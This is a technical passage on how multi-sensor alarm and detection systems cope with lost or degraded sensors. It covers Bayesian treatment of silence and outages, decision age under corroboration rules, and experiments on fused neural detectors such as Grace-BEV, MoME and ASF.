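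Without such a decision, the way a unit fails may determine the new voting rule. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* describes three controllers that vote by switching a current, where cutting the current is the safe action. The system becomes 1-of-2 if one controller's switch fails open and 2-of-2 if it sticks closed. *Graceful Degradation in Functional Safety* (Houtermans, 2026) describes a planned change under IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. In that approach, the system detects the fault, isolates the faulty unit and moves to a predefined reduced rule, for instance from 2-of-3 to 1-of-2.

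All these calculations need a detection probability, which is hard to know. *Decision Fusion with Unknown Sensor Detection Probability* (2013) points out that a designer can calculate a sensor's false-alarm rate from its threshold and noise, but its detection probability also depends on the event, which is unknown. A harbour sensor tested on fishing boats may be much less likely to detect a swimmer.

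### Silence from working and blind sensors

Under Bayes' rule, a sensor report multiplies the odds of a threat by the probability of that report if there is a threat, divided by its probability if there is none. A working harbour sensor stays silent in 10 percent of hours with a threat and 95 percent of hours without one. Its silence therefore multiplies the odds by 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11, which lowers the probability of a threat from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent. A blind sensor is silent whether or not there is a threat, so its silence multiplies the odds by one and the probability stays at 1 percent.

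Silence from a partly blind sensor is evidence against a threat, but weaker evidence than silence from a fully working one. Suppose mud covers half of a camera's view, and a threat is equally likely to be in either half. If the camera detects nothing, the probability of a threat falls only to about 0.6 percent, and if there is a threat, the probability that it is in the muddy half is 91 percent. Tracking software can use this kind of reasoning, which specialists call negative information. *Split Happens!* (2022) treats the absence of a detection as evidence that an object is outside the sensor's field of view. This helps only if the software uses the sensor's true field of view, which may differ from the one in the manual.

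After Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, searchers listened for beacons that had gone dead. Each of the aircraft's two flight recorders carried an underwater sound beacon, but two ships listened for 31 days and heard nothing. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, later calculated how much this silence should lower the probability that the wreck lay within range of the ships' paths. They assumed a 90 percent chance of hearing a working beacon within 1,730 metres of a ship's path and an 80 percent chance that a beacon had survived the crash. Allowing for the likelihood that the two beacons had survived or failed together, they put the chance of hearing at least one at 77 percent. They therefore multiplied the probability of every location within range by 0.23, the chance of hearing neither beacon, and rescaled the probabilities of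 all locations to sum to one.

The wreck lay in the area that the ships had covered. French accident investigators later recovered one of the beacons and connected it to a charged battery, but it produced no signal. Stone and colleagues had drawn a second map assuming that both beacons had failed, and the wreck's position was in a high-probability area on that map. Searchers found it in April 2011, after one week in the zone that the analysis had recommended. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) observes that they would not have found the wreck if they had ruled out the area as already searched.

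Stone and colleagues concluded that they should have calculated the probabilities of beacon failure and of the wreck's location together, and their figures show why. If the wreck was within range, the ships had a 23 percent chance of hearing nothing, which included a 16 percent chance that both beacons were dead. Hearing nothing therefore raised the probability that both beacons were dead, given a wreck within range, from 16 percent to about 70 percent (0.16/0.23). In an alarm system, too, unexpected silence should increase the estimated probability of sensor failure as well as lower that of a threat.

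Stone and colleagues treated two other unsuccessful searches differently. Aircraft and ships had found no floating debris in almost six days of searching. This seemed so unlikely that the analysts put the chance that the search had been ineffective for unknown reasons at 70 percent, which meant no location could lose more than 30 percent of its weight. The sonar that later scanned the seabed had picked up objects as small as oil drums, which confirmed that it was working. The analysts therefore cut the probability of the areas it had scanned by 90 percent. An alarm system can likewise confirm that each sensor is working by checking that it still detects something known to be there, such as a buoy at the harbour entrance.

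### Outages as evidence of attack

A sensor outage may be evidence of an attack, even though the lack of detections during the outage is uninformative. Suppose a sensor suffers an outage in 60 percent of attacks, because attackers often jam it, and in 2 percent of quiet periods. An outage then multiplies the odds of an attack by 30 and raises the probability from 1 percent to about 23 percent. This is stronger evidence than a detection, which would multiply the odds by 18 and raise the probability to 15 percent.

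Statisticians describe such data as missing not at random. The idea goes back to *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976), which sets out when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to go missing. The main condition is that the data are "missing at random", meaning roughly that the chance of losing a value depends only on what the analyst has recorded. The stricter label "missing completely at random", for losses unrelated to anything in the data, came later; *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) notes that Rubin's paper did not mention it.

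Stef van Buuren's *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains the three categories with a weighing scale. If the scale's battery runs out, the lost weights are missing completely at random. If the scale fails more often on soft surfaces and someone has recorded the surface, they are missing at random. If it fails more often with heavy objects, they are missing not at random, and an average of the recorded weights will be too low. Similarly, a loose connector on a harbour sensor fails regardless of threats. A camera is blinded more often in snow, but if the system records the snow and attackers do not favour it, the outage is no further evidence of an attack. Jamming breaks Rubin's condition because the outage depends on the attack itself, which the system has not observed.

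Mohan and Pearl (2018), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, represent this by giving every incomplete variable a companion variable that records whether its value is missing. The analyst sees either the true value or a marker for "missing". For a yes-or-no sensor, this gives the three states described above. The companion variable can have causes, so an engineer can draw an arrow from "attack" to "outage" and include that link in the calculation. Rubin had urged statisticians to consider the process behind missing data far more often.

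The alarm rule should depend on why a sensor was lost. Suppose one of a harbour's three sensors is out, and only one of the other two detects something. The probability of a threat is 1.9 percent if the missing sensor is off for planned maintenance, but 37 percent if it dropped out unexpectedly, which multiplies the odds of a threat by 30. At 37 percent, raising the alarm is worthwhile even if a missed threat is only twice as bad as a false alarm. This assumes that any jamming has not also weakened the two remaining sensors.

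At 23 percent, about three in four such outages still occur without an attack, so an outage alone is a reason to check another sensor or call people to their posts, but a poor reason to fire. Engineers can count outages in quiet periods from their logs, but attacks are rare, so the assumption that outages accompany 60 percent of them is largely guesswork. Van Buuren recommends what-if calculations when data are missing not at random. If outages accompany 20 percent of attacks, the probability of an attack given an outage is 9 percent, and if they accompany 90 percent, it is 31 percent. Making a sensor more reliable in ordinary use also makes its outages more informative. If it fails in 10 percent of quiet periods and 60 percent of attacks, the probability drops to 6 percent.

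An enemy can also make jamming less informative by doing it routinely. *Jamming as Information* (2008), a mathematical paper framed as a war against an invented enemy called the Zerg, observes that jamming hides an aircraft's position but reveals that something is going on. After a year of daily jamming, the defenders may grow used to it or blame a malfunction, and will be less alert when bombers come. In the harbour example, jamming that is as common in quiet periods as in attacks would leave the probability at 1 percent. The paper also warns against predictable jamming. If the defenders learn that an aircraft always starts jamming at 100 kilometres from the radar, the start of the jamming gives them its exact distance.

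### How old the evidence is

A corroboration rule also delays decisions, because a decision that needs several sensors has to wait for the slower ones. *Decision Age* (Monzon Baeza, 2026) measures this delay. The age of a sensor's data is the time since the sensor made its latest delivered observation. Each set of sensors that can satisfy the alarm rule is as old as its oldest data, and the decision age is the age of the freshest such set. Suppose the rule accepts either radar and camera or radar and transponder, and the radar data are 2 seconds old, the camera data 1 second and the transponder data 8 seconds. The two sets are then 2 and 8 seconds old, so the decision age is 2 seconds. Under a k-of-n rule, the decision age is the k-th smallest of the sensors' data ages.

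If n sensors each report every P seconds, with independent timing and a delay of d seconds, an alarm rule that needs k of them has an average decision age of d + P × k/(n + 1). With six sensors that report every 7 seconds and a delay of half a second, the average is 1.5 seconds if the rule needs any one sensor, 5.5 seconds if it needs five, and 6.5 seconds if it needs all six. Adding sensors lowers the average age if any one can raise the alarm, and raises it if all must agree. For periodic sensors, the average always stays below d + P. For sensors that report at random moments, the average age under an all-must-agree rule keeps growing as sensors are added, though ever more slowly.

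Monzon Baeza applied this to a simulated port with six sources.

| Source | Reports every | Delay | Range of ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible-light camera | 1.5 s | 0.30 s | 0.3–1.8 s |
| Infrared camera | 1.7 s | 0.35 s | 0.35–2.05 s |
| Underwater microphones | 2.3 s | 0.40 s | 0.4–2.7 s |
| Coastal radar | 3.7 s | 0.50 s | 0.5–4.2 s |
| Drone | 8.3 s | 0.80 s | 0.8–9.1 s |
| Ship transponder (AIS) | 10.0 s | 1.00 s | 1–11 s |

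The threat is a boat at about 30 knots, which covers the last 100 metres in about 6.5 seconds, so evidence older than that counts as stale. The average decision age rises from 0.75 seconds under a 1-of-6 rule to 7.1 seconds under 6-of-6. The evidence is never stale under rules up to 4-of-6, but it is stale 14 percent of the time under 5-of-6 and 62 percent of the time under 6-of-6. At 5-of-6, Monzon Baeza attributes 42 percent of the average age to the corroboration requirement and 13 percent to transmission and processing delays. The requirement's share falls to 34 percent if all sensors report at the same rate, and to 27 percent under a 3-of-6 rule.

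In the loss experiment, one source stops reporting but the rule still requires five sources. Losing the visible-light camera, one of the fastest sources, raises the chance of stale evidence from 14 to 62 percent, while losing the transponder, the slowest, raises it only to 31 percent.

The range of ages explains this result. Only the transponder and drone data can be more than 6.5 seconds old, which happens 45 and 31 percent of the time respectively. With all six sources working, a 5-of-6 rule can be met without the oldest, so the evidence is stale only when both slow sources are stale at once, or 0.45 × 0.31 = 14 percent of the time. Without the camera, the rule requires all five remaining sources, so the evidence is stale whenever either slow source is, which has a probability of 1 − 0.55 × 0.69, or 62 percent. Losing any of the other fast sources would have the same effect. Without the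 transponder, only the drone data can be stale, so the probability is 31 percent.

Relaxing the rule to 4-of-5 after the camera fails would bring the figure back to 14 percent and improve detection. If the six sources had the detection and false-alarm probabilities of the harbour sensors, the 5-of-6 rule would detect 89 percent of threats with all six working, but only 59 percent after losing one if it still required five. A 4-of-5 rule would detect 92 percent after the loss, but false alarms would rise from about 2 in a million decisions with all six sources to 30 in a million. Under a 6-of-6 rule, losing any source prevents the alarm from sounding until someone changes the rule.

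Monzon Baeza also calculates each source's dominance share, the fraction of decisions for which that source sets the age. This measure is unrelated to modality dominance in neural networks. Under 5-of-6, the drone's share is 42 percent. The paper twice gives 2.1 percent as the combined share of both cameras, but in the loss experiment it gives the same figure for the visible-light camera alone. Recalculating from the reporting intervals and delays gives about 0.6 percent for the visible-light camera and 1.5 percent for the infrared one, so 2.1 percent is the combined share. The error doesn't affect the loss results, but correcting it widens the contrast between the visible-light camera's small share and the harm from losing it, which is among the largest for any source. Speeding up a sensor with a small dominance share would gain little, but a small share is no reason to remove the sensor.

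An unreliable link can do similar damage while raising the average decision age only modestly. When the simulated link to the drone worked only 70 percent of the time, the average rose from 4.2 to 4.8 seconds, but the chance of stale evidence rose from 14 to 24 percent. Monzon Baeza therefore recommends that buyers specify the largest acceptable probability of stale evidence rather than an average age or a maximum network delay.

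None of these figures comes from an operating port. The intervals for the radar and the transponder follow public specifications, and the other four are the author's design choices. The formulas matched a simulation of more than a million decisions almost exactly, which confirms the mathematics but not the assumptions behind it. The model treats the ages of the sensors' readings as independent, so it does not cover sensors that share a congested link. It also leaves out missed detections, which would make a strict rule wait even longer.

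Monzon Baeza suggests showing operators the age of the evidence as a fraction of the age at which it becomes stale. They could then distinguish a track two seconds old from one four minutes old, which can look the same on screen today. Calculating the age requires sensors with synchronised clocks, and many systems set their clocks by satellite navigation. Jamming can therefore let the clocks drift apart, which would make the displayed ages wrong without warning.

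## Experiments on neural networks built to survive a lost sensor

To learn how a fused neural network behaves without a sensor, engineers have to remove the sensor and measure the result. Training adjusts millions of weights together, and none of them represents the condition of a particular sensor, such as the LiDAR. A Kalman filter, by contrast, contains an explicit figure for each sensor's accuracy, so an engineer can remove a sensor by changing one number.

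Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, tested detectors that merge LiDAR and six cameras, using a public collection of driving recordings. BEVFusion-MIT, a widely used detector that merges the sensors on a bird's-eye-view grid, scored 66.9 mAP with everything working and 0.0 without LiDAR. The similarly named but separate BEVFusion-AD and GraphBEV also fell to 0.0, from 68.1 and 68.9 respectively. The cameras still worked, and a detector built for cameras alone scored 32.6, so the missing LiDAR cannot explain why the scores fell from about 33 to 0. Removing all the cameras did far less damage, leaving BEVFusion-MIT at 56.2.

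### How joint training produces dominance

Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to modality dominance, in which a fused network relies too heavily on one sensor. In a toy example of how this can arise, a network must output 1 by adding a LiDAR contribution and a camera contribution, each a feature multiplied by a weight. The LiDAR feature has strength 1, and the camera feature carries the same information at strength 0.3, perhaps because the camera network extracts distance less clearly.

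Training starts with both weights at zero and repeatedly changes each one in proportion to the remaining error and the strength of its feature. The LiDAR weight grows faster, which shrinks the error and therefore the corrections to the camera weight. Training ends when the error reaches zero, with weights of 0.92 for the LiDAR and 0.28 for the camera. The LiDAR then supplies 92 percent of the answer and the camera 8 percent, so the output drops to 0.08 without the LiDAR. A network trained on the camera alone would have raised the camera weight to 3.3 and got the answer exactly right, but joint training stopped once the two sensors together had eliminated the error.

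Some designs are also built to depend on LiDAR. Paek and Kong, in *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space*, give the example of TransFusion, which first finds objects with LiDAR and then refines them with camera data, so without LiDAR it has nothing to refine. Other designs use LiDAR to work out where on the grid each part of a camera image belongs. Software also often fills the missing LiDAR features with zeros, which may never have appeared in training. The drop to 0.0 does not show how much each of these causes contributes.

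### Hiding sensors during training

Modality dropout is the simplest remedy. It hides one modality at random during training so that the network learns to work without it. In the toy example, suppose training hides the LiDAR in a quarter of the steps and the camera in another quarter. The weights with the smallest average squared error then make each sensor contribute 0.6. This raises the output from the camera alone from 0.08 to 0.6, but lowers the output from the LiDAR alone from 0.92 to 0.6. The two together give 1.2, so the output is 20 percent too high when both sensors work.

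No fixed pair of weights suits all three situations. If the network divided the sum by the number of working sensors, each sensor could contribute a full 1 and the answer would be right every time. But the fusion step would then need information about which sensors are working.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained BEVFusion-MIT with dropout and changed nothing else. Its score without LiDAR rose from 0.0 to 12.1, still far below the 32.6 of a camera-only detector. Its score fell from 66.9 to 56.1 with all sensors, from 56.2 to 44.1 without cameras, and from 41.2 to 18.1 with the LiDAR reduced to four laser beams. Much like the toy network, BEVFusion-MIT places the features of both sensors side by side and applies the same learned weights to them whatever the input.

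Dropout works much better when the fusion step can adapt. CMT is a transformer, a type of network that recalculates for each input how much attention to give each piece of data. It is also trained with some sensors hidden, yet in the same comparison it scored 69.7 with all sensors and 37.8 without LiDAR. BEVFusion-MIT's poor result is therefore evidence against combining dropout with rigid fusion, but only weak evidence against dropout itself.

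The share of training steps in which a sensor is missing also matters. Zhang and colleagues varied it in their own system, described in the next part, and found that the system worked well without a sensor only if training had sometimes hidden that sensor. When training never hid the LiDAR, the system scored 5.2 without it. Hiding the LiDAR in 10 percent of steps raised this to 22.1, and hiding it in 25 percent raised it to 32.8. Higher shares brought no further gain. When training never hid the cameras, the score without cameras fell by about half.

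### Separate experts with a router

A network can avoid the compromise between situations by keeping a separate part for each. Park, Kim and colleagues took this approach in MoME, a detector described in *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*. Like CMT, MoME starts with a fixed set of queries, each a candidate object with a rough position. A component called a decoder turns each query into a finished detection by gathering features from the sensors. MoME has three decoders, called experts. One uses only the camera, one uses only the LiDAR, and one uses both.

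A small network, the router, takes as input the features around each query's position, in a window of 5 by 5 grid cells for the LiDAR and 15 by 15 positions in the camera features. It calculates a probability for each of the three experts and sends the query to the expert with the highest. Because only one expert processes each query, MoME is nearly as fast as a comparable detector with a single decoder, taking 274 milliseconds per frame against 270.

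Park and colleagues first trained MoME's experts with both sensors present. They then froze the experts and used labelled examples to train the router to choose the camera expert when they had removed the LiDAR, the LiDAR expert when they had removed the camera, and the expert that uses both otherwise. MoME scored 71.2 with all sensors, 42.5 without LiDAR and 63.6 without cameras.

Park and colleagues also tried running all three experts without a router and keeping whichever detection had the highest confidence score. The score with working sensors fell from 70.3 to 33.4. They explain that the experts' confidence scores were not on a common scale, so a poor detection could outrank a good one. A designer choosing between a main system and a fallback by comparing their confidence would face the same problem.

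Because the router works locally, it can handle a sensor that has lost part of its view, even though its training included only complete sensor losses. In one test, the LiDAR covered only the 120 degrees in front of the car. The router sent 62 percent of queries to the camera expert, close to the two-thirds of the circle that the LiDAR no longer covered. MoME scored 50.6 in this test, and CMT scored 43.9.

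#### Grace-BEV

Zhang and colleagues wanted a smaller addition that would fit existing bird's-eye-view detectors. Their system, Grace-BEV, has two experts that both place camera features on the grid. Expert A uses LiDAR measurements to place them accurately. Expert B estimates the positions from the images alone. A router calculates a number α between 0 and 1 from the average and maximum values of the LiDAR features, and the system mixes the two results:

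camera features = α × (features from expert A) + (1 − α) × (features from expert B)

The system relies entirely on the LiDAR-guided placement when α is 1 and ignores that placement when α is 0. Both terms of the equation contain camera features, so the equation does not weigh the LiDAR against the camera. The LiDAR's own features enter afterwards, in a fusion block that can suppress corrupted data from either sensor because it multiplies every feature by a learned factor between 0 and 1.

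Training has three phases. Expert B starts from an already trained camera-only detector, so that it can detect objects well before the LiDAR can dominate. Zhang and colleagues then freeze it and train the router and fusion block, with the LiDAR missing in a quarter of the steps and the camera in another quarter. Finally, they train everything together, keeping the changes small enough that the experts retain most of what they learned. Grace-BEV adds 1.2 million weights to the 40.8 million of BEVFusion-MIT and 0.05 milliseconds to the processing time per frame.

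The table gives mAP scores from Zhang and colleagues, who ran all of these detectors themselves.

| Detector | All sensors | No LiDAR | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-MIT | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| BEVFusion-MIT with dropout only | 56.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 |
| BEVFusion-MIT with Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
| BEVFusion-AD | 68.1 | 0.0 | 57.3 |
| BEVFusion-AD with Grace-BEV | 69.2 | 34.7 | 65.7 |
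| GraphBEV | 68.9 | 0.0 | 59.2 |
| GraphBEV with Grace-BEV | 69.3 | 34.2 | 64.2 |
| CMT | 69.7 | 37.8 | 61.0 |
| MoME | 70.3 | 40.6 | 61.4 |
| MEFormer | 70.5 | 41.0 | 62.1 |

Grace-BEV prevents the collapse without lowering the normal score. Most of the improvement comes from the router. BEVFusion-MIT with dropout scores 12.1 without LiDAR. Adding only the fusion block raises that to 15.5, adding only the router to 28.5, and adding both to 32.8.

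Without LiDAR, MoME and MEFormer, another transformer detector, score six to eight points higher than Grace-BEV. (MoME's 40.6 is slightly below the 42.5 that Park and colleagues reported.) This gap does not show that they handle the failure better, because a detector without LiDAR can be only as good as its camera network, and these systems use different ones. A fair comparison would need each system's camera-only score.

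Without LiDAR, BEVFusion-MIT scores 32.8 with Grace-BEV, and the camera-only detector scores 32.6. The fused system therefore only meets the minimum for graceful degradation, which is about as much as anyone can expect once the LiDAR data are gone. But switching to a camera-only fallback would give nearly the same score.

Grace-BEV is more useful after a partial loss, when switching to the camera-only detector would discard useful data. With LiDAR limited to the front 120 degrees, plain BEVFusion-MIT scored 20.2, well below the camera-only detector, so using the remaining LiDAR data was worse than ignoring it. With Grace-BEV, it scored 41.1, above the camera-only detector.

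In severe simulated snow, three fusion models scored below CenterPoint, which uses LiDAR alone, both with and without Grace-BEV. CenterPoint scored 55.9. BEVFusion-MIT, BEVFusion-AD and GraphBEV scored between 52.8 and 53.9, and adding Grace-BEV raised them only to between 53.8 and 55.2. The camera is the likely cause, because a camera-only detector fell from 34.3 in clear conditions to 5.9 in snow. Grace-BEV's router examines only the LiDAR, so it cannot respond to a blinded camera, and the fusion block evidently did not suppress enough of the bad data.

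Other fused detectors scored higher in the same snow, at 62 to 64. Park and colleagues list BEVFusion at 62.8, ten points above the figure from Zhang and colleagues, although both papers give 55.9 for CenterPoint. The shortfall may therefore come from how Zhang and colleagues trained these detectors, but one also appears in the paper by Park and colleagues, which lists another fused detector, FUTR3D, at 52.7.

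#### What the routing weight measures

The first version of the Grace-BEV paper said that the router estimated how trustworthy the LiDAR was, and predicted that α would approach 0 when the LiDAR failed. In the revised version, Zhang and colleagues report that α averages 0.81 with a working LiDAR and 0.49 with none, so even without LiDAR, almost half of the camera features come from the path that uses LiDAR to place them. The revised paper therefore says that α is not a calibrated measure of reliability.

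The router's formula may explain why α stops there. The router multiplies the averages and maxima of the LiDAR features by learned weights, sets negative results to zero, multiplies by a second set of weights, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1 with a function that turns 0 into 0.5. The first version prints this formula without constant terms, so if a dead LiDAR leaves only zeros, the total is zero and α is 0.5, whatever the weights. This is very close to the measured 0.49, although the actual program may contain constants that the formula omits.

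Without LiDAR, the system scored only 24.1 with α fixed at 0.5, but 32.8 with a learned α, even though the learned value ended up at 0.49. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference. Perhaps the learned weight helps mainly during training, by changing what the rest of the network learns. An engineer monitoring α could not tell from a value of 0.49 that the LiDAR had failed.

### Attention across sensors in a shared space

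Paek and Kong's system, availability-aware sensor fusion (ASF), combines a camera, a LiDAR and a radar that also measures height, and weighs them separately at each location on a grid. Each sensor has its own network, which produces a grid of features. The grids are all the same size, and ASF divides them into small patches. Features from different sensors are not directly comparable, because training gives them different meanings. ASF therefore uses a small additional network to translate each patch into a shared space, where similar lists of numbers should describe similar objects, whichever sensor detected them.

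For each patch, ASF then compares the three translated lists with a learned reference list, called a query. In the usual form of this attention step, the computer multiplies the query q by a sensor's list f, number by number, and adds up the products to get a match score q·f. It then calculates

weight of a sensor = exp(q·f for that sensor) ÷ sum of exp(q·f) over all sensors

and adds up the sensors' lists in proportion to their weights. (Real systems also scale the scores and repeat the step with several queries.) If the match scores are 2 for the LiDAR, 1 for the radar and 0 for the camera, the weights are 67, 24 and 9 percent. If the LiDAR drops out of the sum, the radar's weight becomes 73 percent and the camera's 27. The weights again add up to 100 percent, so the later layers receive an input of familiar size. This is the adjustment that the toy network with fixed weights could not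 make.

CMT compares each query with every patch from every sensor. ASF needs much less computation because it compares only the patches that cover the same place, one from each sensor. With all three sensors, ASF processes 13.5 frames per second on one graphics card.

Training covers every possible loss instead of choosing losses at random. Three sensors allow seven combinations: each alone, three pairs, and all together. ASF calculates its detection error for each combination and minimises the sum:

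total loss = sum over the seven combinations of (classification error + box error)

The box error measures how much a predicted box differs from the true one in position and size. Training on combinations of sensors, rather than only on the full set, raised the score for detecting cars from 77.5 to 79.3 when every sensor was working. But the number of combinations roughly doubles with each added sensor, reaching 31 for five sensors.

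Paek and Kong tested ASF on recordings from Korea, some made in bad weather. They report average precision for one object class at a time, so their scores can't be compared with the mAP figures above. In their main test, a detected car counts as correct only if the predicted and true boxes overlap by at least half. Removing the camera lowered the score on this test from 73.6 to 72.9, but in normal weather it fell from 71.8 to 64.6. When the boxes were compared from above, ignoring height, the normal-weather score fell by only half a point. Either the camera helps mainly with height, or one of the figures is a misprint.

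A further test covered more combinations, with a looser overlap requirement and a wider area. The table gives the scores for cars, all from one trained network.

| Sensors in use | All weather | Normal | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, LiDAR and radar | 79.3 | 78.8 | 65.8 |
| Without camera | 77.3 | 77.7 | 65.4 |
| Without radar | 76.4 | 78.3 | 57.1 |
| Without LiDAR | 52.7 | 49.1 | 57.2 |
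| With a damaged LiDAR | 58.9 | 58.8 | 58.2 |
| LiDAR alone | 73.0 | 73.0 | 54.5 |
| Radar alone | 47.3 | 40.7 | 56.5 |

ASF loses little without the camera, partly because the camera contributed little in the first place. The camera alone scored 14.8, and Paek and Kong name the camera network as the system's main limitation. Losing the LiDAR does more damage, lowering the score by 27 points to 52.7. That is still above the 47.3 for radar alone, so the camera provides some benefit when the LiDAR is missing.

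Removing the radar lowers the score by half a point in normal weather but by almost nine points in heavy snow. An average over all weather would make the radar look dispensable, although it matters most when the other sensors are weakest.

ASF does not always ignore harmful data. With the same weights, it scored 54.9 on buses and lorries using LiDAR alone, but 53.0 when a working camera was added. Under overcast skies the gap was much larger, with 74.8 for LiDAR alone and 60.1 with the camera.

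### Switching off a failed sensor

Unlike the systems described so far, which adjust to a failure without identifying it, *M3F-UAV* (Gao, Ying and colleagues, 2026) explicitly identifies when a sensor has failed. The system locates drones in a simulated city from colour images, depth images, LiDAR and the radio channel between the drone and a base station. During its general training, it receives random subsets of these four inputs and must reconstruct the features of one remaining input from the others, as well as estimate the drone's position.

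Each input also has a failure discriminator, a small network that uses the input's features to label it reliable or failed. The system removes any input labelled as failed before fusion. The fusion network needs no modification because its training already included missing inputs. Software could also show the label to an operator or pass it to a planner.

Gao and colleagues train the discriminator on simulated failures, blacking out the colour and depth images completely and adding severe noise to the LiDAR and radio data. These are easy cases, and training on them gives no reason to expect the discriminator to recognise a half-covered lens, a LiDAR turned slightly on its mount or a convincing false signal, which would look quite different. To keep the experiments simple, they also assume that at most one input fails at a time, which excludes cases where a shared cause makes several fail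 together.

A label with only two values also forces an all-or-nothing choice between using a sensor and switching it off. In Paek and Kong's results, the system scored 58.9 for cars with a damaged LiDAR and 52.7 with no LiDAR, so a discriminator that correctly identified the damage and switched the LiDAR off would have lowered the score by about six points. Switching off the damaged camera would have made almost no difference, because the system scored 77.6 with it and 77.3 without it. The right response depends on how useful the damaged sensor still is, which a label such as "failed" does not indicate.

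### Repairing the merged features

All these methods require training a new network or retraining an existing one, which takes a lot of work if engineers have already approved the detector for use. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) leaves the finished detector unchanged and adds a module that repairs the grid of merged sensor features before it reaches the original detection layers.

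The Post Fusion Stabilizer has 3.3 million weights and works in three steps. It first rescales the features across the whole grid to correct general shifts, such as those caused by darkness. It then estimates how reliable each grid cell is. During training, the target for this estimate is the share of the cell's LiDAR points that survived a simulated fault, so a cell that kept 3 of its 12 points has a target of 0.25. On the road there is no undamaged count to compare with, so the module has to infer the share from the features. Finally, two small networks compute corrections, which the module applies mainly in cells with low estimated reliability.

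The module changes almost nothing at the start of training, when it applies less than 1 percent of its rescaling and about 2 percent of its correction. Training increases these shares only if doing so improves detection. About half of the training examples have no fault, which discourages needless repairs. With BEVFusion, the score on undamaged data rose from 69.2 to 69.5.

The gains under faults were moderate. In simulated low light the score rose from 58.8 to 63.2, and with all cameras missing from 62.6 to 63.8. When the LiDAR lost most of its beams, it rose from 12.1 to 17.5, which still leaves the detector close to useless. Dong and colleagues tested eight kinds of fault, and complete LiDAR loss was not among them. Their module would probably struggle with it, since it receives the merged grid and cannot recover camera information that the original fusion step has already discarded. (Scores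 for similar faults also differ widely between papers. Zhang and colleagues measured 41.2 for BEVFusion-MIT with a LiDAR reduced to four beams.)

Dong and colleagues also ran six existing detectors through the same faults. Four of them scored lower with darkened camera images than with no camera images at all. BEVFusion scored 58.8 in low light and 62.6 without cameras, while MoME scored 44.6 and 63.8. MoME was designed to handle sensor failure and had the best score on undamaged data, yet in low light it scored 14 points lower than plain BEVFusion. This suggests that designing a network to cope with missing data does not also prepare it for degraded data.

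### Can a network infer the health of its own sensors?

The behaviour of MoME's router offers a likely explanation for this result. Park and colleagues counted how many queries it sent to each expert.

| Condition | Expert using both | LiDAR expert | Camera expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sensors working | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| No LiDAR | 8% | 0% | 92% |
| No cameras | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Mud on the camera lenses | 81% | 15% | 4% |
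| Fog | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Snow | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| Night | 99% | 0% | 1% |

The router detects a missing sensor almost perfectly, but in fog, snow and darkness it chooses the expert that uses both sensors, much as it does on a clear day. That choice may still be reasonable, since MoME scored 43.0 on real night-time recordings, higher than the LiDAR-only detectors in the same comparison. But someone monitoring the router for warnings would see nothing unusual in any of these conditions. The router was trained with only three labels, none of which meant that both sensors were present but one was giving poor data.

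Attention weights have a different limitation. They always add up to 100 percent, so they show only how well each sensor matches relative to the others. In the example above, match scores of 2, 1 and 0 gave weights of 67, 24 and 9 percent. If bad weather lowered all three scores by 2, the weights would stay the same. A system that slows down when its sensors deteriorate needs an absolute measure of their quality, which these weights don't provide.

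A measured health signal comes from outside the fusion network. Examples are the number of laser echoes per rotation, the time since the last image arrived, the radar's temperature, and a check that a camera still detects a known object. When a sensor's data is lost completely, such signals are faster and simpler than anything a network can infer, and they need no training examples. MoME's router had to be trained to recognise a missing LiDAR, which a counter of incoming data would have detected at once. The software could pass the counter's result directly to the fusion step, which would then leave the sensor out of an attention sum or select the right expert.

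Measured signals miss other faults, such as mud on a camera lens. They can also be ambiguous, since a LiDAR's echo count may fall because the sensor is failing or because the road is open and empty. In these cases, the system has to detect the fault from the sensor data itself, preferably by comparing it with another sensor's data, and a learned estimate can do this separately for each part of the scene. Inferred availability is therefore a useful addition to measured health, especially for partial faults, but the experiments don't support using it as a replacement.

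A combined design would still need a rule for when to drop a degraded sensor. MoME scored 19 points lower with dark images than with no images, so switching the cameras off would have helped. Software could have detected the darkness from the images' average brightness. In Paek and Kong's work, however, the damaged LiDAR was worth keeping. Engineers can decide such cases in advance by running the system on the same faults with the sensor on and off, and recording the level of damage at which the sensor starts to make results worse.

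Like the performance floor, the scores in these experiments do not measure whether a network reports a lost sensor. Training a network only to raise these scores does not teach it to give a warning. Designers have to add a warning separately and test whether the network's stated confidence falls along with its performance.

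## Benchmarks with simulated faults and real bad weather

To compare how detectors cope with faults, researchers need many scenes with the same fault and correct labels. Real storms rarely provide both, so most tests use corruption benchmarks, in which software removes or distorts a sensor's data in clean, labelled recordings, usually at several severities. The original labels remain correct because these changes don't affect where objects were in the scene. Researchers then run existing detectors on the altered recordings, without retraining them, and compare the scores with those from the clean recordings.

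Much of this work uses nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 twenty-second scenes from Boston and Singapore. The recording cars carried six cameras, five radars and a LiDAR with 32 laser beams. Besides mAP, the collection has its own nuScenes detection score (NDS). Half of the NDS is mAP, and the other half measures how accurately the detector describes the objects it found, such as their position, size and speed. Missed objects therefore lower the NDS less than mAP.

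### Four benchmarks in four years

In 2022, Yu, Tao and colleagues built nuScenes-R, an early benchmark with simulated faults, and described it in *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*. They chose seven kinds of fault that they had seen on real vehicles and applied them one at a time. To simulate dirt on a lens, they sprayed mud on transparent film, photographed it against a white background, and pasted the spots onto the recorded images. To simulate a bad connection, they repeated the previous frame.

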